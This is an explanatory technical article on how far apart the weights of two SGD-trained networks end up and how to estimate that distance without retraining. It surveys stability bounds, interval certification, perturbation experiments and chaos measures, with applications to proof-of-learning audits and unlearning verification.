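# The distance between the weights of two SGD-trained networks, and how to estimate it without retraining

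## Two training runs and the distance between their weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually sets them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. Two runs of the same training recipe rarely end with the same weights, because the recipe leaves some choices to chance. Even when those choices are fixed, rounding errors can make the runs diverge. The distance between the two sets of weights matters to an auditor who re-runs somebody's training to check that it happened as claimed, and to anyone who wants to know whether a network is still influenced by data that its owner promised to delete.

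Measuring the distance between the weights of two trained networks takes one line of code. But training the second network can take as much compute as training the first, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the distance from a single run.

### How training moves the weights

It helps to treat all the trainable numbers of a network as one long vector, w. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that turns up often in this literature, has about 274,000 of them. The loss, L(w), measures how wrong the network's predictions are on some set of examples, and its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD moves the other way. At each step it takes a small random batch of training examples, averages the loss over the batch, and updates the weights:

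wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ)

Here t counts the steps, Bₜ is the batch at step t, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. An epoch is one pass through the training data. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. With batches of 128, an epoch took 390 steps and 200 epochs took 78,000. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) trained the same network for 63,000 steps, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold at step 32,000 and again at step 48,000. It also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, but derivations usually start from the plain formula above.

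The weight distance between two networks of the same shape is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) length of the difference between their weight vectors:

‖w − w′‖ = √( Σᵢ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)² )

Tiny differences in many weights add up to a much larger distance. If each of ResNet-20's 274,000 weights differs by 0.01 between two runs, the distance is 0.01 × √274,000, or about 5.2.

### What can differ between two runs

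Two training runs can differ in four ways. They may start from different initial weights, since most recipes draw these at random from a distribution centred on zero. They may see the data in a different order, since the training program usually reshuffles the examples every epoch and so fills the batches differently. One run may lack an example or have different labels. Random augmentation, such as flipping or cropping pictures, also alters what the network trains on. An experimenter can repeat any of these random draws exactly by reusing the seed (the starting number of a random-number generator).

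No seed controls the fourth source of randomness, floating-point noise. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel and may add them in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, saw a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Switching the effect off in cuDNN, the low-level GPU library they tested, made training about 15% slower. The noise starts small but grows during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all other randomness removed, runs on ordinary processors had identical weights after 10,000 steps, while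 the weights of runs on GPUs diverged within 100.

To isolate the effect of one of these differences, an experimenter can use paired runs, which are two training runs that share everything except one stated difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) train a network up to a chosen step, copy it, slightly change the weights of one copy, and then train both copies on identical batches with identical noise. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to labels. It trains three networks from the same initial weights, with the examples in the same order. One network gets the correct labels, another gets labels randomly shuffled once, and the third gets labels reshuffled every epoch.

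Removing an example takes more care than changing a label. If the experimenter deletes the example and then reshuffles the data, nearly every batch changes, so the runs differ in more than the missing example. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, avoid this in their analysis by removing the example from the existing sequence and leaving the rest unchanged.

### How a gap grows or shrinks

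How further training changes an existing gap between the weights depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature and determines how the gradient changes when the weights move slightly. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 75 billion for ResNet-20, so researchers mostly work with summaries. One is the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

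With a single weight the Hessian is just one number, h, and the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Take the loss L(w) = ½hw². Its gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent turns w into w − ηhw, which is (1 − ηh)w. A second run, starting from w′, ends up at (1 − ηh)w′. Subtract one from the other:

new gap = (1 − ηh) × old gap

Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the initial gap 1. If the curvature is +1, the loss is a bowl and both runs move towards the bottom. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, so after ten steps it is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If the curvature is −1, the runs start near the top of a hill and move apart. Each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, so it is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 after ten steps and would be nearly 13,800 after a hundred.

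Two runs in a bowl can also move apart. At this learning rate, a curvature above 20 makes the factor smaller than −1. Each run then overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started, and the gap between the runs grows and changes sign at every step.

A real network has many directions, each with its own curvature, so one part of a gap can shrink while another part grows. To a first approximation, each step multiplies the gap vector by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian and I the identity matrix. But H changes as the weights and batches change, and a difference in the data adds a new term to the gap whenever the affected example comes up. The figure of 13,800 therefore can't be reliably extrapolated to a real run. Kwok and colleagues derived exponential growth for the linear case but did not find it in ResNet-20. The toy example predicts fairly well whether a small gap will grow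 or shrink over a few steps, but it is a poor guide to the gap's size at the end of training.

### Why a raw distance needs a yardstick

Whether a weight distance of 80 is large depends on the network. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured distances between networks trained independently with different seeds. The average was 81 for a small network trained on handwritten digits, so two of these networks 80 apart would be about as far apart as independent runs are on average. For VGG11, a larger image classifier, the average was about 800, so a distance of 80 would be much smaller than expected from independent runs.

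Geometry supplies a rough yardstick. For two vectors of the same length r with an angle θ between them, the cosine rule gives

‖x − y‖² = r² + r² − 2r² cos θ

If the vectors are random and independent, and the number of dimensions is large, cos θ is close to zero. The dot product of x and y is a sum of d terms, one per dimension, each as likely to be positive as negative, so the terms largely cancel and the total typically grows only like √d. The terms of the squared length r² don't cancel, so it grows like d. The cosine is the dot product divided by r², so it is around 1/√d, or about 0.002 for 274,000 dimensions. The last term of the equation is therefore negligible, and the distance is about √2 × r, or 1.41r. In a simulation in Wegner's *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (2021), a hundred random points in 100,000 dimensions had an average length of 316.2 and were on average 447.4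 apart, a ratio of 1.41.

Two networks with separately drawn initial weights are therefore about 1.41r apart before training. After training, the rule is only a rough guide, since trained weights are not random draws. A measured distance is a better yardstick. Jia and colleagues measure the weight distance between two networks trained independently with the same recipe, which they call the reference distance, and report other distances as fractions of it.

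### A large distance can leave behaviour unchanged

Even with a yardstick, a weight distance says less about behaviour than one might expect. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = a₁σ(u₁x) + a₂σ(u₂x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose the weights (u₁, u₂, a₁, a₂) are (3, −1, 1, 2). Swapping the two neurons changes the weights to (−1, 3, 2, 1). This only reorders the two terms of the sum, so the output is the same for every x, but the distance between the two weight vectors is √34, or about 5.8, which is more than the length of either vector (about 3.9).

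The same holds for any hidden layer whose neurons share one activation function, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out in general form. A layer of n neurons has n! such reorderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes. Two layers of ten neurons each allow about 13 trillion. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list other symmetries, including rescaling. With the ReLU activation (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes.

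Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other before measuring reduces the distance only modestly. When Ito and colleagues searched for the reordering that brought two independently trained networks closest together, the distance fell by about 7% for VGG11 and by at most 20%, for the network trained on digits. Finding the best reordering is computationally intractable, so a better one may exist. The reordering they found nearly eliminated the loss barrier between the networks, even though most of the distance remained. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between the two weight vectors exceeds the interpolated losses of the endpoints.

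L2 distance is somewhat informative, so Frankle and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write in an appendix that "there is no clear interpretation of L2 distance." In the small image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues trained as paired runs, larger distances went with higher barriers, though they found little or no such relation in fine-tuned language models. If the distance is close enough to zero, the two networks' outputs must nearly agree on any fixed set of inputs, because outputs vary continuously with the weights, but a large distance does not imply that the outputs differ.

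### Why anyone wants an estimate

Two kinds of check still rely on weight distance. In the first, the trainer logs the batches used and saves copies of the weights along the way (checkpoints), and a verifier re-runs parts of the training. The distance between a recorded checkpoint and the recomputed one is the reproduction error, and the verifier has to decide how much of it to attribute to floating-point noise. The second check concerns the deletion of training examples. Naive retraining removes an example by training again from scratch without it. Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights instead, and the distance from the result to the naively retrained network is the verification error. Thudi and colleagues point out that anyone who can compute this error already has the retrained network and could simply use it. Approximate unlearning therefore needs a surrogate, a quantity that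 stands in for the weight distance and can be computed without the second run.

A surrogate can be used in three ways. It can bound the distance, so that the true value never exceeds the surrogate (or does so only with a small, stated probability). It can rank training set-ups, so that those with a larger surrogate also have a larger distance. Or it can predict the distance to within some tolerance. Success at one of these implies little about the others, as some invented numbers show.

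| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Bounds? | Ranks? | Predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | | | |
| Surrogate 1 | 50 | 60 | 55 | yes | no | no |
| Surrogate 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| Surrogate 3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | no | yes | roughly |

Researchers often judge a surrogate by its Pearson correlation with the measured distance, which is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Multiplying every value of the surrogate by the same positive constant doesn't change the correlation. Surrogate 2 therefore has a correlation of 1 even though its values are all ten times too small. Surrogate 3 has a very slightly lower correlation, although it is the only one whose values can be used directly as estimates of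 the distance. Surrogate 1 has a correlation of 0.33, but it is the only one of the three that could support a guarantee.

The distinction matters for unlearning error, which Thudi and colleagues propose as a surrogate for verification error. They compute it from the learning rate, the number of steps, the curvature and the total change in the weights over one training run, and they report that it correlates strongly with the measured distance. The correlation is evidence that unlearning error can rank distances, but it doesn't show whether the value of unlearning error is close to the true distance or safely above it.

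## One changed training example: bounds from stability theory

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) derived upper limits on how far apart the weights of two SGD runs can drift when the runs differ only in one of their n training examples. They used these limits to try to explain why networks trained by SGD often do almost as well on new data as on their training data.

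Uniform stability links weight distance to generalization. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any dataset changes the expected loss on any given example by at most ε, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the training loss and the loss on new data is then also at most ε. To find such an ε, they track the distance between the weights of networks trained on the two datasets. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss by at most L × d, a small weight distance guarantees a small change in loss, though networks with similar losses can still have weights that are far apart.

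### The growth recursion

The argument needs three constants. The step size α is the learning rate, written η earlier. The gradient bound L is an upper limit on the length of the gradient of the loss on any single example, at any weights. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient changes, so that the gradients at two weight vectors a distance d apart differ by at most β × d. In terms of the Hessian, the curvature in every direction is between −β and β.

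Suppose each batch holds one example, and call the distance between the two weight vectors the gap. At a shared step both runs use the same example z, and the difference between them becomes

(w − w′) − α(∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w′; z))

where f is the loss on one example. The gradients differ by at most β times the gap, so the new gap is at most (1 + αβ) times the old one. At a differing step the runs use different examples, and the two gradients might point in opposite directions. Each run moves by at most αL, so the gap grows by at most 2αL. (If the second run skips the example instead of using a replacement, as when someone deletes it, only one run moves and the limit is αL.) This gives the growth recursion:

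shared step: new gap ≤ expansion factor × old gap

differing step: new gap ≤ old gap + 2αL

In the worst case, the gap lies along a direction of curvature −β and a shared step multiplies it by 1 + αβ. Convex losses never curve downwards, so they have no such direction. Strongly convex losses curve upwards by at least some γ > 0 in every direction, so shared steps shrink the gap.

| Loss | Expansion factor | Step size allowed | Bound on the expected gap after T steps |
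|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1 − αγ | α ≤ 1/β | 2L/(γn) |
| Convex | 1 | α ≤ 2/β | (2L/n) · Σα |
| Non-convex, constant α | 1 + αβ | any | (2L/(βn)) · ((1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1) |

The last bound isn't among the theorems of Hardt and colleagues, but it follows from the same recursion.

### Convex losses

If SGD picks examples at random, the changed one comes up with probability 1/n at each step. For a convex loss, the expected gap therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step, and adding up the steps gives

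E[gap] ≤ (2L/n) · Σα

With L = 1, n = 50,000 and a constant α of 0.1, the step sizes over 100,000 steps add up to 10,000, so the bound is 0.4. If the training program reshuffles the data every epoch instead of drawing examples independently, this bound holds for every run, not just on average. At one example per step, 100,000 steps are two epochs, so the changed example comes up twice and adds at most 0.2 each time. Larger batches don't change the expected growth per step, because with a batch size of b, an example comes up b times as often but contributes only 1/b of the gradient.

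For strongly convex losses the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. Each step adds at most 2αL/n to the expected gap, while the curvature shrinks the gap by at least a fraction αγ. The two effects balance when the gap reaches 2L/(γn). With γ = 0.01 and the other values as before, that is 0.004, which the convex bound reaches after 1,000 steps. Adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights makes a convex loss strongly convex. The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit far from the minimum, so Hardt and colleagues confine the weights to a bounded region to keep L finite.

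### Why non-convex losses are harder

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the full factor 1 + αβ applies at every shared step. If αβ is 0.01, a thousand steps multiply a gap by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With L = 1, n = 50,000, α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the bound in the table reaches 8.4 after 1,000 steps. Neither run can move more than αL per step, so the gap can never exceed 2L · Σα, whatever the shape of the loss. The bound in the table overtakes this much cruder limit after about 1,350 steps and adds nothing from then on. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives the continuous-time version of the bound, (2L/(βn)) · (e^(βt) − 1), which also grows exponentially with the total training time t.

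Hardt and colleagues keep the bound from growing exponentially by making the step size decay at least as fast as c/t, for some constant c. The expansion factor at step t is then at most 1 + βc/t, which is less than e^(βc/t). Multiplying these factors from step t₀ to step T adds their exponents, and the sum of 1/t over that range is about log(T/t₀). The product is therefore at most about (T/t₀)^(βc), which grows as a power of the number of steps.

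The proof also uses what they call a burn-in period. Until the changed example first comes up, the two runs are identical, and the chance that it has come up by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. If the runs are still identical at t₀, the expected gap at the end is at most

(2L/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc)

With L, β and n as above and c = 10, the step size falls to 0.1 by step 100. If the runs are identical up to step 1,000, the bound after 100,000 steps is 0.04. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so it has no burn-in period. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for it when the loss is non-convex.

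A later t₀ leaves less time for the gap to grow but makes it likelier that the runs have already separated. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best compromise gives

ε ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

This theorem bounds the change in loss. If the changed example comes up before t₀, the bound relies on the fact that such a loss can't change by more than 1. The distance between weights has no such limit, so the theorem gives less information about it than the convex theorems do.

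### What Hardt and colleagues measured

Hardt and colleagues also measured the distance on four datasets. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on MNIST (handwritten digits), a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and the much bigger AlexNet on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They also trained a language model, a recurrent network (LSTM) with two layers of 200 units, on 929,000 words of the Penn Treebank.

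In each case they set aside one random training example, then made a second dataset by replacing another example with it. They trained a network on each dataset with the same random seed and recorded the Euclidean distance between the two networks' weights, layer by layer, every 100 updates.

The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so Hardt and colleagues conclude that their bounds are pessimistic. The CIFAR-10 runs show this slow growth well because they used constant step sizes and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. As the burn-in argument predicts, the distance could grow much faster when the changed example came at the first step. The effect was strongest for AlexNet, where they compared a substitution at the start of each epoch with one at the end.

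The measurements also give some support for using the bounds to rank set-ups. Halving the step size roughly halved the difference between training and test error, and this difference often rose and fell with the weight distance. This is indirect evidence that the distance is proportional to the step size, as in the convex bound.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how loose the bounds are in absolute terms, because Hardt and colleagues normalise the distances, split them by layer, and don't report the value of the bound. They also don't describe a control pair trained on identical data, so floating-point noise may account for some of the distance.

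### Whether a better proof would help

A bound can be loose because the proof is wasteful or because its assumptions allow losses much worse than those of real networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, distinguished these causes by constructing losses that behave as badly as the assumptions permit. Their losses are quadratics in which the difference between the two swapped examples lies along a single direction of constant curvature λ. Every differing step pushes the gap in the same direction, and every shared step multiplies it by 1 − αλ, so the pushes add up if λ is zero and compound if it is negative.

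For convex and strongly convex losses, these examples match the rates of the upper bounds, which are T/n (at constant step size) and 1/n respectively. So no proof from the same assumptions can improve the bounds by more than a constant factor.

Zhang and colleagues did improve the bound for the non-convex case with decaying steps. Instead of choosing one cut-off t₀, they average over the step at which the changed example is first used. For reshuffled data and more than one epoch, this changes the bound from order T^(a/(1+a))/n to order Tᵃ/n^(1+a), where a = βc. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 2.7 times smaller when a = 0.1, n = 50,000 and T = 100,000.

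Their result for constant step sizes matters more here, since many training recipes keep the learning rate constant for thousands of steps. They construct a smooth non-convex loss for which the change in loss is at least e^(aT/2)/n², where a is now a constant tied to the step size. So with a constant step size, any bound that assumes only smoothness must grow exponentially in T. Real networks grow apart more slowly because they have structure beyond smoothness, and a useful bound has to use it.

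Several later papers extend the theory without adding such structure. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends the non-convex argument from the final weights to the whole training path, but it still requires a global gradient bound and steps that shrink as c/t, with c below 1/β. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses momentum, which Hardt and colleagues left as an open question. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. The expansion factor in its analysis falls towards 1 as training goes on, but the rate still depends on β.

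### Putting in numbers from a real network

The training recipe gives the step sizes, the number of steps and the number of examples, but not L or β, and for most networks neither exists in the strict sense. In a tiny network with output a·u·x, the derivative with respect to a is u·x, which is unbounded if u is. The slope of the ReLU activation jumps at zero, so no finite β covers it. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, enforces a finite L, as Hardt and colleagues point out, but it does not lower β. Weight decay at rate μ reduces the expansion factor to 1 + α(β − μ), but μ would have to exceed β for the gap to shrink.

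*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2018) estimates both constants for a convolutional network with about 18,000 weights, trained on MNIST. The largest gradient norm recorded during training gave an L of about 79, and the largest Hessian norm gave a β of about 1,692. These maxima cover only the points that training visited, so the true worst-case values are at least this large.

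With β at 1,692, a constant step size of 0.001 gives an expansion factor of 2.69, and ten steps multiply the bound on the gap by about 20,000. Even if the convex theorem applied, it would require a step size below 0.0012, while the ResNet-20 recipe of Frankle and colleagues starts at 0.1. Decaying steps keep the bound finite and fairly small, but only because the network hardly trains. Kuzborskij and Lampert computed their bounds with a step size of c/t at step t, with c = 0.001. Over 60,000 steps, these step sizes add up to about 0.012, less than a single step at a learning rate of 0.1.

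Their own theorem replaces β with a smaller quantity, which depends on the average curvature and the loss at the starting weights and on how much the gradient varies between examples. They can do this because they use on-average stability, which averages over datasets drawn from the same source, whereas uniform stability takes the worst dataset. The bound is tighter when training starts in a flat region with a low loss, so it suits networks that start from pre-trained weights. The theorem covers a single pass over the data. In the MNIST experiment, the new bound was about ten times tighter than that of Hardt and colleagues, and tighter still when training started from pre-trained weights.

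That comparison is weaker than it looks because the value of c they used, 0.001, breaks two of the theorem's conditions. The first requires c to be at most 1/β, which is about 0.0006 for the estimated β, and the second puts the limit below a billionth for a run of 1,000 steps, so their curve is an estimate, not a guarantee. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, later computed the same kind of bound for a small network on a toy dataset and found that it was consistently invalid and mostly tracked the noise around the true error.

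### Bounds computed along the training run

Another remedy is to replace the worst-case constants with quantities measured during training. The term 2αL is the easier one to replace. It is the same whether the swapped examples are nearly identical or have nothing in common, even though the runs should barely separate when the examples are nearly identical. For models that learn a probability distribution over their weights, *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) instead uses the expected difference between the gradients of the two examples. Both gradients are taken at the weights of the same run, so measuring this difference doesn't require a second run. The shared steps still need an expansion factor.

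Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, also object that global constants are unavailable for non-convex losses, and they replace them with quantities measured along the actual training path. But their theory tracks the network's outputs, so it does not estimate the weight distance.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the weights without assuming any L or β. The method fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and the hyperparameters, and allows up to a chosen number of examples to be removed or replaced. In the simplest version, each weight gets an interval that at first contains only its initial value. At every step, the method computes the range of gradients that any weights in the current intervals and any permitted change to the data could produce, then widens or shifts the intervals to cover every possible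 update. The final intervals are certain to contain the weights of every permitted run, so two such runs can be no farther apart than the diagonal of the box that the intervals form.

The guarantee is sound but can be very loose, because intervals ignore how quantities depend on each other. Take the bowl L(w) = ½w² from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight known to lie between 0 and 1. The gradient is w, so it also lies between 0 and 1, and the updated weight is 0.9w, which lies between 0 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic subtracts 0.1 times the gradient's range from the weight's range as if the two were unrelated, and gets −0.1 to 1. The width grows to 1.1 when it should shrink to 0.9. Although the loss is convex, the interval grows by the factor 1 + αβ of the non-convex worst case. In a network with many weights, even narrow intervals form a box with a long diagonal. Sosnin and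 colleagues describe more precise shapes than boxes, but the most precise require solving NP-hard optimisation problems.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use this method to compute stability for a given training run, and they report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds. Their bounds also stay valid at learning rates above 2/β, where the convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues no longer applies. For 500 examples and 100 steps, computing bounds for 100 different numbers of changed examples took only two to four seconds.

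The networks were small, however. For MNIST they trained one hidden layer of 16 neurons on 50 features computed from each image, with fewer than 1,000 weights in total. For ImageNet and for language models they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen network. They clipped gradients, usually at 0.1, and tighter clipping gave tighter bounds. Adding layers loosened the bounds, and they warn that long training can make the bounds vacuous. Their deepest classifier had five hidden layers and their longest run took 2,500 steps, whereas Jia and colleagues trained all of ResNet-20 for 78,000 steps.

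## One tiny perturbation: how far identical runs drift apart

Stability bounds allow the gap between two runs to grow by a factor of up to 1 + αβ at every step. Kwok and colleagues tested how fast it grows in practice by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in one tiny change to the weights. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce clearly different networks. The size of the change had almost no effect on the final distance between them.

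### Copying a network and perturbing one copy

The design adapts an earlier experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who trained a network up to step t, copied it, and trained each copy with its own random batches and data augmentation. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues did much the same in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). Both groups found that copies made near the start of training ended with a loss barrier between them, while copies made after the first few epochs did not. But the copies' batches and augmentation differ until the end of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the final gap these differences cause directly and how much comes from training amplifying a small early gap.

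Kwok and colleagues therefore remove all the randomness after the copy. They add a perturbation to one copy,

w′ = w + σε

and then train both on identical batches, with identical augmentation and deterministic operations. As a control, they confirmed that pairs trained without a perturbation ended with exactly the same weights, so floating-point noise can't account for any of the distances they report.

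The vector ε is about as long as the network's initial weight vector, so σ = 0.01 moves the weights by about 1% of that length. A batch perturbation points along the gradient of the loss on one freshly drawn batch, so it is equivalent to an extra training step of a chosen length. A Gaussian perturbation points in a random direction, because its entry for each weight is a random sample from the distribution used to initialize that layer.

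At the end of training they compare the two copies in four ways:

- the weight distance (L2);
- the loss barrier, estimated from 11 evenly spaced points on the line between the two weight vectors;
- the loss barrier after reordering the neurons of one network to bring it as close as possible to the other;
- the similarity of the networks' internal representations, using a measure called Angular CKA. This takes the activations that 1,000 inputs produce near the end of each network and checks whether the same inputs look alike to both. It is an angle, from 0 for perfectly similar representations to π/2 for dissimilar ones.

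### Sensitivity falls within the first few hundred steps

The main test case was ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.1 over a 500-step warm-up and then fell linearly. A batch perturbation with σ = 0.0001, applied before the first step, produced a large barrier. Changing one weight by about 0.01% of its typical initial size also produced a large barrier, even though this disturbance is smaller than hardware noise.

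The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through training, only a perturbation of 10% still produced a barrier. The learning rate was still rising at step 125, so the early drop in sensitivity can't be due to smaller steps and must come from some change in the network's state.

At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation hardly mattered. Later, the networks were more robust to random perturbations than to batch perturbations. Batch perturbations are probably the better guide to the effect of deleting data, since removing an example also changes the weights along a gradient.

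Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers between the two copies, although the same method does lower them between networks that start from different random weights. Kwok and colleagues therefore think the copies are unlikely to be the same network with its neurons shuffled, but a better search might still find a reordering that works. The copies' internal representations also suggest that the networks are different. They differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, and averaging the copies' outputs improved accuracy more when their representations were less alike.

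Kwok and colleagues also varied the training recipe. A warm-up ten times as long made training less sensitive, while the Adam optimizer (which scales each weight's steps using its past gradients) made it more sensitive and increased weight distances. A wider, shallower network with a similar number of weights was the most stable option. Combining it with the long warm-up helped further, but perturbations at the start still produced barriers.

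The paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and that weight decay reduces it, but an appendix reports the opposite for both. The batch-size comparison is also hard to interpret because the network with larger batches trained for only 10,000 steps.

### Fine-tuning is more stable, but longer pre-training can hurt

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new task. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late pre-training checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1% left barriers close to zero. Runs that started from earlier checkpoints were more sensitive, and runs that started from random weights were more sensitive still.

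In other networks, longer pre-training sometimes had the opposite effect. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT, a language model commonly fine-tuned to classify text, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training and fine-tuned each on several tasks. On two of these, QNLI and RTE, which test whether one text supports another, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with more pre-training when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Among four vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models), the one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had the highest barriers, ten times those of an otherwise similar model.

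Kwok and colleagues suggest that BERT may overfit its pre-training data and become brittle, citing the 2-million-step checkpoint's lower accuracy on QNLI and RTE before any fine-tuning. On QNLI, that checkpoint scored 44%, while the two less trained ones scored 52% and 54%. But guessing would give about 50%, so these scores are weak evidence of what the checkpoints had learned. After fine-tuning, the 2-million-step checkpoint was the most accurate of the three.

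### The final distance barely depends on the perturbation

In ResNet-20, neither the loss barrier nor the weight distance grew exponentially during training. The curves for different perturbation sizes were so similar that Kwok and colleagues plotted only their average.

The table shows their fine-tuning results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with the perturbation applied at the very start. It compares the final distance with the prediction of a proportional estimate calibrated on the smallest perturbation.

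| Perturbation σ | Measured distance | Proportional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 39.41 | 39.41 |
| 0.001 | 39.46 | 3,941 |
| 0.01 | 40.41 | 39,410 |

A thousandfold larger perturbation increased the distance by 2.5%, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Changing the set-up affected the distance far more. It was about 68 when Kwok and colleagues swapped the two datasets, training the network on CIFAR-10 first and then on CIFAR-100.

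Proportional estimates come from treating training as linear. If every step multiplies the gap by I − ηH, the final gap is

w′_T − w_T ≈ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ··· (I − ηH₀) σε

and doubling σ doubles it. The formula holds only while the gap is small enough for both runs to see nearly the same gradient and curvature. Once they have moved farther apart than that, their later paths depend on the shape of the loss around each of them, and the size of the original push hardly matters.

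A loss with two valleys shows how this happens. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses L(w) = ¼w⁴ − ½w² as a toy model of training, with minima at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0 between them. If the learning rate is 0.1 and two runs start at 0.001 and −0.001, the gap of 0.002 at first grows by about 10% a step, but the runs then settle in different valleys and the final distance is 2. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the initial gap is a hundred times larger and they reach the valleys about 48 steps sooner, but the final distance is still 2. If both runs start on the same side, at 0.001 and 0.002, they end in the same valley and the distance shrinks to zero. In all three cases the formula captures the early growth and then predicts that the gap shrinks to zero, because the curvature at the bottom of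 each valley is positive. That prediction is correct only for the pair that ends in the same valley.

This is a problem for bounds as well as predictions. Suppose a bound has the form K × σ, with the same K for every perturbation. For the bound to hold at the smallest perturbation in the table, K must be at least 39.41/0.00001, or about 3.9 million. The bound for σ = 0.01 is then at least 39,410, nearly a thousand times the true distance. A proportional surrogate ranks the three perturbations correctly, but the measured distances are so close together that the ranking is of little use.

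An estimate for a missing training example has the same problem if it multiplies the example's gradient by a fixed amplification factor. It can work while the gap between the weights stays in the linear range. Beyond that range, an estimate based on the training recipe is more likely to work than one based on the size of the initial change.

### Exponential growth happens, but it soon stops

Physicists measure this kind of sensitivity with Lyapunov exponents, which are average rates of exponential separation. If two runs start a small distance d(0) apart and are d(τ) apart after τ steps, the exponent over that time is

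λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ)/d(0))

A positive exponent means the runs separate exponentially, and a negative one means they converge.

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) estimated exponents for a network of 83 weights that classifies iris flowers. They used every training example at every step, so training involved no randomness. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences between weights. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance grew irregularly, not exponentially. The curves for perturbations from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻² had similar shapes but different scales, so the distance may still have depended on the perturbation's size. At a learning rate of 1, most pairs separated exponentially at first, with an average exponent of about 0.33, or 39% growth per step. Growth then stopped, and the distance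 often began to oscillate. In a larger network trained on MNIST, the distance levelled off at a value that depended on the learning rate.

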